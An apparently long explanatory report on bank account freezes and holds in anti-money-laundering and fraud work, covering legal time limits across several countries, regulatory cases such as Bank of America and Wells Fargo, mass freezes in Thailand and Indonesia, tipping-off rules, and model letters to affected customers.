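Banks have a good reason to stop money before they know the facts, because each transfer in a laundering chain can take only minutes. CryptoPotato's *Thailand Freezes 10,000 Crypto Mule Accounts*, citing the head of a Thai trade association for crypto exchanges, describes how criminal groups move money through several bank accounts, gather it in one, convert it into digital assets and send it abroad.

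A freeze also does damage quickly. Tenants miss rent and can be evicted, which returning the money later does not undo. A small firm cannot pay its staff or suppliers. A legal commentary in the National Law Review also lists delayed business acquisitions and failed property sales.

A restriction does most to stop a launderer in its first minutes, and extra days help only if somebody uses them to investigate. Every extra day adds to the harm to an innocent customer. If λ innocent customers enter a restriction each day and stay in it for T days on average, λT of them are without their money at any moment. Suppose the invented bank flags its 14,985 innocent customers over a year, or about 41 a day. If it froze each customer's money for two weeks, about 575 of them would be without it at any moment, compared with about seven if each freeze lasted four hours.

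A customer who waits two weeks for a 20-minute review spends nearly all that time in a queue. Some cases need longer because the customer has to find documents or another bank has to answer a question, but the bank can usually choose a milder restriction than a freeze while it waits.

### From one payment to the whole account

The table sets out a suggested scheme, from the mildest restriction to the most severe. The law may require something stricter or more lenient in a particular case.

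| Restriction | Grounds | Time limit | Who decides | Money to live on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | An alert on that payment | Noon on the next working day | Software may start it; a named analyst may extend it | Usually unaffected |
| Block the disputed sum | A written reason to suspect that particular money | Seven days | Named analyst | Analyst checks that enough remains |
| Limit outgoing payments | Reason to expect more suspect payments | Seven days, renewable with new reasons | Named analyst | Regular bills and ordinary card spending continue |
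| Freeze the account | Evidence that a milder restriction would fail, or a legal order | One working day, then a fresh decision | Named analyst, then a second reviewer | Bank arranges an allowance, with official consent if the law requires it |

Under this scheme, a full freeze comes up for review sooner than a block on part of the money because it does more harm per day. Some full freezes are still right. If a thief has taken over Maria's account, freezing it protects her, and an account that receives only payments from scam victims has no ordinary use for a freeze to disrupt.

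Blocking only the disputed sum can accidentally freeze the whole account. Suppose Maria had $1,100 of her own before the $9,400 arrived. If the bank blocks $9,400 at once, she can still use the $1,100. But if the $9,000 has already gone abroad, the account holds only $1,500, and a block of $9,400 would tie up all of that and about two and a half months of her wages. The bank should cap the block at what is left of the suspect payment, which is $400 if it treats the transfer abroad as coming from that payment. If the authorities want to recover the rest from her wages, they can ask a court.

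Limiting outgoing payments suits cases where the bank is more worried about a customer's next transfer than her last one. Maria could still pay her landlord and use her card up to her normal monthly spending, but she could not send money to anyone new. A launderer could get around this by using payees he set up months earlier, so an analyst should check the list of permitted payees before approving it.

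The bank also has to decide what happens when a deadline passes and nobody has reviewed the case. Extending the restriction automatically would defeat the purpose of the deadline, but releasing the money automatically would help launderers whenever the review team is busy. For a hold based only on an alert, release is the better default, provided the system warns a manager a few hours beforehand. Once an employee suspects the money is criminal, the bank may commit a crime by releasing it, so the law determines when it can do so.

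### Legal clocks

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the National Crime Agency has seven working days to answer a British bank's request for consent to a payment, counting from the first working day after the bank's report. If it does not refuse in that time, the law treats the bank as having consent. If it refuses, investigators have a further 31 days to seek a court order over the money. If they don't get one, the bank may make the payment.

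Since 2017 a court has been able to extend the 31 days by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 extra days. Investigators must show that they are working diligently and need more time. The longest possible wait is therefore about seven and a half months. *Arrest Without Reason* (Adkins, 2026) describes the British limit as "in effect a 38 day" one, but this figure adds working days to calendar days and leaves out the extensions.

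HSBC got consent for Shah's first payment on the seventh working day, the last day allowed for a reply. Consent for two of the later payments took five working days in one case and two in the other.

The Act's time limit starts only when the bank makes its report. If software freezes Maria's account on the 1st and the reporting officer reads the file on the 11th, those ten days do not count towards the limit. A British bank therefore needs its own deadline for getting the file to the officer after an account is frozen. The officer must then decide quickly whether he suspects the customer.

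British law leaves some room for living expenses. A bank may process payments below a set amount without asking for consent. Since January 2024, when an account mixes suspect and clean money, the bank may also let the customer use the rest if it holds back at least the value of the suspect part. For Maria, that means blocking a sum and leaving the wages alone.

The European Union's AML Regulation will set a shorter initial wait. A firm that has reported a suspicious transaction will be able to carry it out if it has assessed the risk and the authorities have not told it not to within three working days.

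The United States has no such consent procedure for ordinary suspicious payments. According to the National Law Review commentary, a bank's statement that it has restricted a customer's account for "BSA compliance" does not by itself establish how long the restriction may last. That depends on the account agreement, the applicable regulations, the bank's actual concern and any court or agency order. A bank generally has 30 days to file a SAR, but this reporting deadline neither entitles it to keep the money for that long nor obliges it to release the money on day 30.

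Some American deadlines apply whatever the bank calls its review. Regulation CC sets out how soon banks must make many deposits available, including cheques, and a bank that holds a cheque for longer because it doubts the cheque will clear needs facts to support that doubt. Some events, such as a government request for information about a customer, do not in themselves oblige the bank to act against the account. An American bank should therefore record its authority for each restriction, such as a clause in the contract, and a date on which somebody must reconsider the restriction.

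### Waiting without a limit in Jersey and Guernsey

Jersey and Guernsey, two self-governing islands with large offshore banking sectors, also require consent but set no time limit for the decision. A bank refuses the customer's instructions until the island's financial intelligence unit answers, so the customer can be unable to use the money indefinitely even though no court has frozen the account.

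Compliance officers and the authorities have little reason to take risks. Adkins, a lawyer who represents customers in these cases, argues that a compliance officer faces prison for failing to report and no penalty for reporting, while the authorities can avoid a decision by doing nothing. In *LMNB v Credit Suisse* (2023), Lieutenant Bailiff Marshall, a judge of Guernsey's Royal Court, thought that banks almost inevitably made such reports on a "play it safe" basis, and that the authorities probably refused consent for the same reason.

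*Give Me My Money Back* (2026), by his own firm, Collas Crill, gives a milder account. Much of the money in Guernsey comes from abroad, so the authorities often have to refer concerns to foreign police, which takes time. The firm also describes innocent people who attracted suspicion because they disliked questions about family wealth, or because a fire or flood had destroyed their records. Some get their money released by supplying the missing evidence, although the bank may not be able to tell them what it suspects.

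If that fails, a customer can bring what lawyers on the islands call a private law action. She sues the bank for breach of contract and proves that it refused her instruction. The bank replies that it suspected the money was criminal. This defence is so easy to establish that, according to Adkins, the customer has conceded it in every reported case. It would normally end the case, but the court lets her try to prove that the suspicion, though genuine, was wrong. She must show on the balance of probabilities that the money is not the proceeds of crime, and the bank stays in the case to test her evidence.

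Shah's claim for compensation depended on whether the reporting officer had honestly suspected him. In a private law action, the court decides whether the money is clean. A customer who wins gets access to it but may get no compensation for the delay, because the bank's suspicion was a valid defence.

She has the heavy burden of proving a negative, perhaps about a fortune that her grandparents made, and Adkins notes that it is unclear whether she must rule out every crime by anyone at any time. Marshall took a practical view of missing records in *Credit Suisse*. But a lawsuit makes sense over millions in a family trust, not over Maria's $9,400, so a time limit would help people with sums like hers far more than a right to sue.

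### Bank of America and Wells Fargo

Regulators have documented the harm from automated freezes most fully in two American cases, both about fraud controls. In July 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acted against Bank of America over debit cards used to pay unemployment benefits. The account below comes from the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

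Bank of America ran these cards for 12 states. In the summer of 2020, with millions of people newly unemployed, cardholders filed a surge of reports of thefts from their cards. Until then, the bank's investigators had been able to compare the place of the transaction with the customer's home, watch cash-machine footage or contact the customer. On 28 September the bank introduced a "Fraud Filter", software that checked each claim against three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically rejected it and froze the account. A person who reported a theft could also lose access to the rest of her benefits.

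According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, a significant number of criminals had obtained benefits and then filed false claims to get more. But the bank knew that the filter could not identify them reliably. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that finding fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which was "unmanageable" at that volume.

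By June 2021 the bank had rejected about 188,000 claims based only on the filter's judgment of the customers, which was wrong. The filter affected more than 100,000 cardholders. Those with frozen accounts went weeks, and in some cases months, without benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

From 4 October 2020, a fault stopped the filter from freezing accounts, and the bank discovered this about two months later. On about 17 December it froze the accounts that the filter had flagged in the meantime, except where it had reversed its decision or the customer had asked it to reconsider. Some of the freezes therefore came ten weeks after the flag. The need for speed does not explain freezes that late, because the bank had had time to look at the accounts.

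Customers then struggled to get their accounts unfrozen. In California, the bank generally made them prove their identity again to the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. The bank had not told the agency about the filter. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for customers whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. It then began using a "block", which customers could lift by confirming their identity directly with the bank. Any firm that automates freezes should first check how many customers its release team can handle in a day, because the software can freeze accounts much faster than the team can release them.

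The CFPB prohibited Bank of America from freezing unemployment-benefit card accounts solely because of an automated fraud filter. It also ordered the bank to repay customers the value of the transactions they had disputed, add a lump sum for the harm the freeze caused, and pay more to anyone who could show larger losses to an independent administrator. The bank paid penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the OCC. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the redress at hundreds of millions of dollars in *CFPB Repeat Offender Enforcement Cases* (2025). Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC has since ended its own order.

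Wells Fargo's freezes affected far more people, for a shorter time each. From at least 2011 to October 2016, when the bank believed that one deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze every account the customer held there in full. Customers could not reach their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it. CFPB (2022) recorded that the bank was paying over $160 million to more than a million customers, at least $150 each. Maria earns about $1,500 in two weeks, so $150 would replace a tenth of the pay she could not use. The CFPB did not say how many of the suspected deposits were fraudulent.

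In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter". But according to the order, the software picked out suspect accounts for employees to review, so Wells Fargo froze a million customers' accounts even with people involved. The bank usually responded to one suspect deposit by freezing everything, so an employee who agreed with the software about the deposit also cut off the customer's access to their wages. The CFPB required the bank to hold only the deposit, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, when that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still use a full freeze where appropriate. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that the order had ended.

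Neither case concerned money laundering. A bank that stops fraud is protecting itself and its customers from loss, but under AML law, releasing frozen money may be a crime. The CFPB's order also excluded from redress some customers whose accounts Bank of America had frozen because of AML inquiries conducted with law enforcement. The orders therefore do not establish that an automated AML freeze is illegal.

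The evidence of harm from fraud freezes also applies to AML freezes, because a tenant misses the same rent in either case. The CFPB treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A bank could argue that an AML freeze has a larger public benefit, but that would be hard to argue for freezing wages it does not suspect. Wells Fargo's change of practice also shows that a very large bank can hold one item instead of freezing everything.

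### Mass freezes in Thailand and Indonesia

In Thailand, police and banks were tracing money from scam victims through "mule accounts". According to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025), they had widened their tracing to recover more for victims, and so suspended more accounts. Wider tracing can also affect people who only sold something to a mule, such as a street vendor who receives stolen money as payment for noodles.

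Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 shop owners, vendors and workers complained on social media that banks had frozen their accounts without warning, and long queues formed at cash machines. Officials disputed the word "freeze". In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), a senior digital ministry official said that only funds from suspected accounts were affected and that other transactions continued as normal. But the next day officials announced that banks would change their processes to avoid catching innocent accounts, which suggests that practice had not matched the policy.

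The number of frozen accounts is also disputed. Tomas (2025), in *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers’ Accounts*, put it at more than three million. But the minister's count in The Nation's *Digital ministry freezes 1.18 million mule accounts* is 1,183,326 from November 2023 to January 2026. That is about 10,100 a week, almost the same as the 10,000 that officials gave for 7 to 11 September. The official figures therefore show no sign of a jump that week. More likely, the wider money trail had begun to reach people who had no connection with scams.

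Before the protests, a bank took three to seven days to unfreeze an innocent customer's account. The central bank cut the wait to four hours, or one working day at most, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Banks were to suspend only the suspect sum and tell the customer by text message or in the app the same night. If the police found no grounds for a seizure within seven days, the bank had to release the money. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* adds that officials gave priority to accounts holding 100 to 500 baht, a few dollars, and to merchants with regular sales.

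Officials released only 11 of the first 100 or so cases they reviewed. The Nation reports that most of the rest had a direct link to the money trail, whereas Pattaya Mail quotes a central bank official who blamed "verification limitations". The first explanation suggests that nine in ten complainants were involved in fraud, and the second only that officials had not managed to check them. Even a direct link to the trail is weak evidence of fraud, since the noodle vendor has one too. More than 1,300 people had asked the ministry's centre for help, but only 300 supplied the four details it needed, such as the account number. A form that immediately rejects incomplete requests might have spared the other thousand or so a wait.

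Fear of freezes also worked against the crackdown by pushing honest customers towards cash, which is harder for the authorities to trace than bank transfers. Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed that month's unusually high withdrawals to the freezes. Many merchants also took more payments in cash. People were paying normally again by October.

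Thailand kept the policy and added rules around it. *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes central bank guidelines on fraud and mule accounts that took effect in December 2025. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a refund scheme for victims from August 2026 gives firms seven days to carry out an order to lift a freeze and transfer the money, and gives a dissatisfied party 30 days to challenge the decision in court. The authorities closed over 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). Thairath reports that officials still concede the measures may affect innocent people, and direct those people to a telephone hotline.

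Thai crypto exchanges have tried a much milder measure. They lock any transfer of 50,000 baht (about $1,500) or more for 24 hours while the customer completes identity checks, including one by video. This delays every customer who makes a large transfer, but by a day at most if the checks go well. CryptoPotato reports that the exchanges froze more than 10,000 accounts under the measure, but not how many belonged to innocent customers.

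In 2025 Indonesia's financial intelligence agency, PPATK, had banks suspend transactions on accounts because they had been inactive for some months. It had found that criminals bought or took over dormant accounts to move money from online gambling and other crimes. Owners who objected had to fill in an online form and visit their bank, and the review could take up to 20 working days. After a public outcry in July, PPATK said it had reopened more than 28 million accounts. The financial regulator later issued common rules for how banks classify and manage dormant accounts.

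Dormancy is weak grounds for suspicion, because millions of people have an old savings account. Freezing a dormant account usually does less harm than freezing the account that receives wages, but some owners keep emergency money there and discover the freeze only when they need it. A bank could instead ask for proof of identity before the first payment out of a dormant account. That would take the owner a few minutes and stop many of the people who had bought or stolen the account.

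### A small sum in India and a large one in South Africa

Gurpreet Singh, who lives in the Indian city of Ludhiana, had received his salary in an HDFC Bank account since 2017. In October 2023 the bank froze it because police in Surat, in another state, had linked a payment of 2,038 rupees, less than $25, to online fraud. Singh said the payment was from a borrower repaying him. He asked the bank several times to restore the account, but it remained frozen for nearly three years, according to Hindustan Times' *Consumer panel pulls up bank for freezing customer’s account for 3 years*.

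In September 2026 a consumer commission ordered HDFC to unfreeze the account and pay him 25,000 rupees, including his legal costs, or about 23 rupees for each day he had waited. If the bank delayed further, it would owe him 500 rupees a day, up to 100,000. The commission held that the bank could have blocked only 2,038 rupees. HDFC said it had followed police directions. A bank cannot simply ignore the police, but it can ask them whether blocking the disputed sum would be enough, and keep the answer on file.

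India's home ministry approved a national procedure for such cases in January 2026. According to Indian press reports, banks must lift a hold after 90 days unless a court or other competent authority has ordered them to return the money to a victim. Under that limit, Singh would have got his account back in January 2024. But 90 days is a long time to go without a salary, so the limit works much better when a bank blocks a particular sum than when it freezes the whole account.

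A small restriction can also be wrong. In a Manipur case reported by The Indian Express (2026), the State Bank of India blocked only 9,000 rupees in a police officer's salary account. The bank said complaints of fraud in two other states had been linked to the account but did not substantiate this, and the consumer commission awarded 40,000 rupees in compensation and costs. The officer had died during the case, so his widow had taken it over.

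A South African court upheld a freeze in *Cuba Dumakude v Bidvest Bank*, where the bank had much better evidence. In February 2025, a company, Hill Side Trading, obtained a tax refund of about 3.28 million rand using invoices that the tax authority later found fraudulent. Within days it sent 900,000 rand to Cuba Dumakude's personal account at Bidvest. The company's bank, Capitec, warned other banks about the fraud, and Bidvest froze the account shortly afterwards. Dumakude sued for the release of 448,838.35 rand.

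Dumakude argued that Capitec's warning was hearsay. According to a legal commentary in Mondaq, the court rejected this because the warning concerned the account that had paid him, and so gave Bidvest solid grounds to act. Bidvest's contract also allowed it to suspend an account without notice if it suspected unlawful use, and the tax authority had served Bidvest with a notice that the bank had to comply with. Dumakude could not explain the payment and had no invoice or contract for it. His account had been inactive before the money arrived, and he had tried to withdraw large sums soon afterwards.

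The commentary cautions that the ruling does not give banks an unlimited right to freeze accounts. It treats objectively reasonable grounds for suspicion as necessary, whereas honest suspicion was enough for HSBC in England. A bank that automates its response to warnings should therefore check what each one is about. A warning that names the account a payment came from justifies stopping that payment at once, but a message that only mentions another bank's "concerns" about a customer justifies a closer look and perhaps a short hold.

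Some of the facts against Dumakude resemble Maria's. He received a large payment from a stranger and tried to move the money on almost immediately. He had no documents to explain the payment. Maria has a bill of sale and a hospital invoice, but she will not know to send them unless the bank tells her what it needs.

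## Telling the customer what was decided and why

Maria's bank can ask her for the bill of sale even if it has filed a SAR about her, as long as it keeps the report secret. Many banks tell customers much less than the law allows. A customer who does not know which payment caused the trouble cannot show that the bank has misunderstood it.

FinCEN and four banking regulators warn in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that revealing a SAR could alert a suspect, discourage firms from reporting and endanger the people who file. But Maria already knows that $9,400 arrived on a Tuesday, so refusing to mention it to her protects nobody.

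### What the tipping-off rules forbid

In the UK, section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* makes it an offence to reveal that somebody has reported a suspicion, if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation that might follow. The section applies to information that a person received through work in a regulated business such as a bank. It covers internal reports to the bank's nominated officer as well as reports to the authorities. An analyst could therefore commit the offence by telling Maria that the file has gone to the nominated officer, even if the bank never files a SAR.

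It is also an offence to reveal that a money laundering investigation is under way or being considered, if this is likely to prejudice the investigation. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison. The person must know or suspect that the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation, a requirement that the Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* explains for disclosures about reports.

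The Court of Appeal first considered section 333A in July 2026. In 2018 the Serious Fraud Office telephoned William Osmond, a solicitor, about £4 million that his client had lent towards buying a house in Mayfair. Osmond called the client the next day, then flew to Malta to discuss it with him. The answers he later gave investigators came from those discussions. A jury convicted him of tipping off and of forging a letter to the client, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence.

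In *R v William Osmond* (2026), the Court of Appeal refused Osmond leave to appeal. Lord Justice Males explained that the likelihood of harm is judged at the time the person spoke, so it is no defence that none followed. Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises professionals to assume that telling a client about any investigation is risky. That is sensible advice about investigations, but a bank that asks a customer to identify the sender of a payment she received has not told her about one.

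The European Union's AML Regulation will impose a broader ban from July 2027. A firm will not be allowed to reveal that it has sent or will send a report, or that it has assessed a transaction for a possible report, whether or not disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. A bank therefore will not be allowed to tell an innocent customer that it considered reporting her and decided against it. Until then, national laws based on a 2015 directive impose a similar ban.

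British and American banks should also avoid that kind of reassurance. If a bank tells customers when it has not reported them, those who receive no such assurance can infer that they have been reported.

In the United States, a bank may not disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists, whether or not the disclosure would harm an investigation. But the regulations exclude from this ban "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents upon which a SAR is based". According to FinCEN, a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a payment even if a knowledgeable customer could deduce that the bank may have filed a SAR. It may also ask where money came from, warn a customer about money-mule schemes, and tell her that it is closing her account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity.

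### Separating the report from everything else

Different rules apply to the SAR, the facts behind the alert, how the model works and the reason for closing the account, but firms often treat all four as one secret.

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a SAR | Secret if disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation; banks should treat it as always secret | Secret | Secret |
| Facts behind the alert | Bank may discuss the payments, but not a report or investigation | Bank may discuss the payments, but not that it assessed them for a report | Bank may discuss dates, amounts and parties |
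| Working of the model | Customer may ask about the logic of a solely automated decision | Customer may ask about the logic of a solely automated decision | No general duty to explain |
| Reason for closing the account | Specific reasons for contracts made from 28 April 2026, with exceptions | Reasons for closing a basic account, with exceptions; from July 2027, an explanation of any automated decision | Bank may explain, but has no general duty to |

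The bank should discuss the facts with the customer before it decides anything, because her answer may settle the matter. If it restricts her account, it should tell her which payment is affected, what she can still do with her money and which documents would help. The closure notice can give the bank's reasons for closing the account. The bank should keep the SAR from her at every stage, although a court may later require some disclosure.

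The bank can also describe its model in general terms without tipping anyone off. It can say that its software looks for money that leaves an account soon after arriving, which any launderer already assumes. But if Maria's bank revealed its exact threshold, such as flagging accounts that pass on more than 80% of a transfer within a day, launderers would pass on 79% to avoid being flagged.

### Notice and reasons

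A customer who loses her account needs time to find another bank and a reason that she can challenge. For contracts made before 28 April 2026, British law provides for two months' notice and does not generally require the bank to give a reason. HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* gives customers with later contracts at least 90 days' notice. The notice must include an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why the account is being closed. It must also tell her how to complain to the bank and whether she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

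The bank need not give any notice if it cannot carry out legally required customer due diligence, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its payment services are linked to a serious crime, including money laundering. Other exceptions cover closures required by immigration law or a regulator, and customers whose own business appears to involve crime. If a customer abuses staff or gave false information to open the account, the bank can close it without waiting 90 days but must still promptly send the customer a notice with reasons.

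Filing a SAR does not automatically entitle a British bank to close an account without notice. Honest suspicion was enough for HSBC to delay Shah's payments, but a bank needs reasonable grounds to use the serious-crime exception to the notice requirement.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) describes how the industry shaped this test. An earlier draft required reasonable belief, and firms objected that this was much harder to meet than the tests in other financial-crime laws. The Treasury expects the new rules to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years. Larger business customers can agree to give up the protections in their contracts.

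Another law that conflicts with the notice rules overrides them only "to the extent of the conflict", so a bank that must leave a SAR out of its explanation still owes the customer 90 days' notice, information about complaints and whatever reasons it can lawfully give. The exceptions allow a bank to close an account without giving notice or reasons, but it may still explain why, provided it does not tip the customer off. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA updates guidance on its role under the Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2026), the FCA revised its guidance on 7 May to match the new rules, nine days after they took effect.

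These rules cover closures, but a customer with a held payment needs an explanation much sooner. The EU's 2015 payment services directive requires a firm that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, if possible, give its reasons and explain how to correct a factual mistake, unless other law forbids this. The UK kept that rule after leaving the EU. The directive also provides for two months' notice when a firm ends an open-ended contract.

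EU law gives more protection to basic payment accounts, which banks must offer to consumers who live legally in the EU. A bank may close one only on listed grounds, such as deliberate use for illegal purposes, and must generally give its reasons in writing two months ahead. It can close the account immediately for illegal use, and can withhold the reasons if disclosing them would be contrary to national security or public policy.

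In Australia, AUSTRAC encourages open communication because customers who fear losing their accounts may disclose less about what they do, which makes the risk harder to assess. Its guidance is mainly about businesses that banks consider high-risk. Some customers are also reluctant to discuss sensitive matters with frontline staff, so AUSTRAC suggests talking to them about the channels they can use. It also says that reporting a customer does not automatically oblige the bank to stop serving them.

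### What the EU Court requires of an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out how to explain an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, indicated that she might not pay. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. An Austrian court found that it had not told her enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice.

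The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

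Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much that person may see. A bank should therefore make sure its contract with a software supplier allows it to show an authority how the score works.

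The ruling applies only partly to AML decisions. The right that the Court interpreted covers only decisions that are solely automated, including a score that a lender relies on heavily, as in SCHUFA. If an analyst really makes the decision, the customer may have to rely on other rights, such as the right to an explanation that Article 76(5) of the AML Regulation will guarantee from July 2027. EU law also allows legislation to restrict access to personal data to prevent crime, and the 2015 AML directive requires member states to do so where necessary. A bank that withholds information on this ground should be able to name the law it relies on and explain why that law covers the information.

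The Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result works better for credit than for money laundering. A borrower who learns that a smaller debt would have improved her score can pay some of it off, but a launderer who learns that waiting another day would have prevented the alert knows how to avoid the next one. A bank can avoid this problem by explaining what evidence would have changed its decision. For example, "We would have made the payment if we had seen an invoice" helps an honest customer much more than a dishonest one, who would need a forged invoice that still looked genuine after the bank called the company named on it.

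The Court did not consider suspicious activity reports (SARs), though its procedure for trade secrets would suit them, because an authority could check the secret material without showing it to the customer. But a company has up to a month to answer a request for personal data, and can sometimes take two months more. A customer with a payment on hold can't wait that long, so the bank should explain the hold without waiting for a formal request.

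### Three letters to a student

Linh, an invented student from Vietnam, opened an account with a British bank in September 2026, when she started a master's degree in Leeds. Between 28 September and 2 October, an uncle sent her £6,000, an aunt sent £5,400 and her father's business partner sent £4,800. They had pooled the money for her tuition. On Monday 5 October she asked the bank to send £15,900 to a company that collects fees for her university.

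The account was new, three strangers had paid into it and nearly all the money was about to leave, so the system raised an alert and held the payment. An analyst extended the hold, and the reporting officer filed a SAR and asked the National Crime Agency for consent to the payment. The bank might then write this:

> We cannot process your payment. After a review, we have decided that your account no longer fits our strategy, and we will close it in 30 days. We cannot discuss this decision further.

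*AML and UDAAP* (Reimann, 2022) reports that banks often give this reason when an account worries their AML staff. Reimann invents a customer, Tom, whose bank notices a news story about his step-brother's fraud conviction and an old loan between them. The bank closes Tom's account without asking about the loan, then answers his complaint ten days later with a form letter that repeats the phrase.

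Linh learns no more from her letter than Tom did from his. She might send another copy of her passport, but proof of identity would not explain a payment from somebody else. The letter also breaks the new notice rules, unless an exception applies. The bank would struggle to argue that it had reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime when it had not asked her any questions.

A well-meaning employee might instead write this:

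> Our system has flagged you for possible money laundering. We have reported this to the National Crime Agency and are waiting for its permission to make your payment. Please be patient while it investigates.

Linh would find this much more helpful, but it reveals both a report and an investigation. If she were a money mule, she could warn the people who had recruited her, and they could empty their other accounts that afternoon. The employee might argue that he thought she was innocent and expected no harm, but that would be a weak defence when his bank had just reported a suspicion about her. In the EU or the United States, the likelihood of harm would not matter.

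A third letter asks for what the analyst needs:

> We have not yet made your payment of £15,900 for university fees, which you requested on 5 October. Your card still works, and your regular bills will be paid.
>
> We need to understand three payments you received between 28 September and 2 October, for £6,000, £5,400 and £4,800. Please send us:
>
> - your university's invoice for the fees
> - a short note saying who each sender is and how you know them
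> - a message or letter from each sender explaining the payment
>
> You can upload these in the app or bring them to a branch. If you don't have one of them, tell us what you can send instead. An analyst will read your reply within one working day, and we will write to you again by 5 p.m. on Friday 9 October, even if our checks are not finished.
>
> If you think we have made a mistake, call the number below and ask for a different analyst to review the hold. You can also complain to us, and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free.

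Linh can answer the letter in an evening. It gives a date for the next message but not for the payment, because the bank can't promise to release money while it is waiting for consent. It also doesn't falsely blame a technical fault, because Linh would then wait for somebody to fix it instead of sending the invoice.

If she never replied and the bank decided to close the account, it could tell her that it had asked about three payments totalling £16,200 and received no answer. That reason is specific enough for her to challenge, and it does not mention a SAR.

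The National Law Review advises customers to identify the payment, connect it to records, explain why a third party paid, and state exactly what they want the bank to do. It also suggests asking which department is responsible for the review.

The bank should send the same kind of letter to every customer whose payment it holds, whether or not it has filed a SAR. Otherwise the choice of letter can reveal the report. Write r for the share of restricted customers whom the bank has reported, v for the share of those who get a vague letter, and u for the share of unreported customers who get one. The chance that somebody with a vague letter has been the subject of a report is then

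rv / [rv + (1 − r)u].

Suppose a bank has reported 30% of the customers it restricts, and sends vague letters to 95% of the reported customers and 10% of the others. Anyone who gets a vague letter then has an 80% chance of having been reported. If both groups get the same kind of letter, the chance stays at 30%. A bank that says less to reported customers to be safe may therefore give them a clue that they were reported.

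If an AI agent drafts the letters, the bank should not give it access to the SAR records, so that it cannot leak their contents. The bank can then show employees pairs of letters, one to a reported customer and one to a customer with a similar case and no report, and ask them to guess which customer was reported. If they are right much more than half the time, the wording is revealing who was reported.

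### Whether banks keep too much secret

American regulators issued their joint statement after people commenting on payment fraud asked what banks may tell customers. According to the National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications*, the rule that underlying facts are not confidential dates from 2010. This suggests that some banks had been unsure about it for 15 years.

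The same article explains why employees prefer silence. An employee who accidentally reveals a SAR may lose her job, and the bank may face penalties. If she says too little, the customer may complain, but the consequences for her are usually much smaller. The article treats even a hint of an internal investigation as a risky disclosure. Yet FinCEN allows banks to tell a customer that a restriction may relate to suspicious activity, and most customers would infer from this that someone is investigating. Employees need approved wording because few of them will risk their jobs on such a fine distinction.

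It is less clear whether the statement gives customers any new rights. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* suggests that customers may now be entitled to more, but the regulators wrote that they were not changing any legal requirement. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to make explanations mandatory. The British rules are a useful precedent because they require reasons but still allow for secrecy. But a bank could respond to such a rule with a new stock phrase, so regulators would have to read some of the letters banks send.

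Silence can also hide unfair patterns. In Reimann's example, the bank had sent a disproportionate number of its closure notices to Spanish-speaking customers in poorer areas, and neither Tom nor the bank had noticed. She recommends testing for such differences. A British bank could check whether it holds tuition payments from some countries far more often than from others, and how many of the affected students turn out to have an invoice.

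Defenders of secrecy reply that even partial reasons show criminals how to avoid detection. A customer learns little from one letter, but a gang with 50 mule accounts can compare the letters sent to all of them. If each letter named the feature that triggered the alert, the gang would soon know most of the rules.

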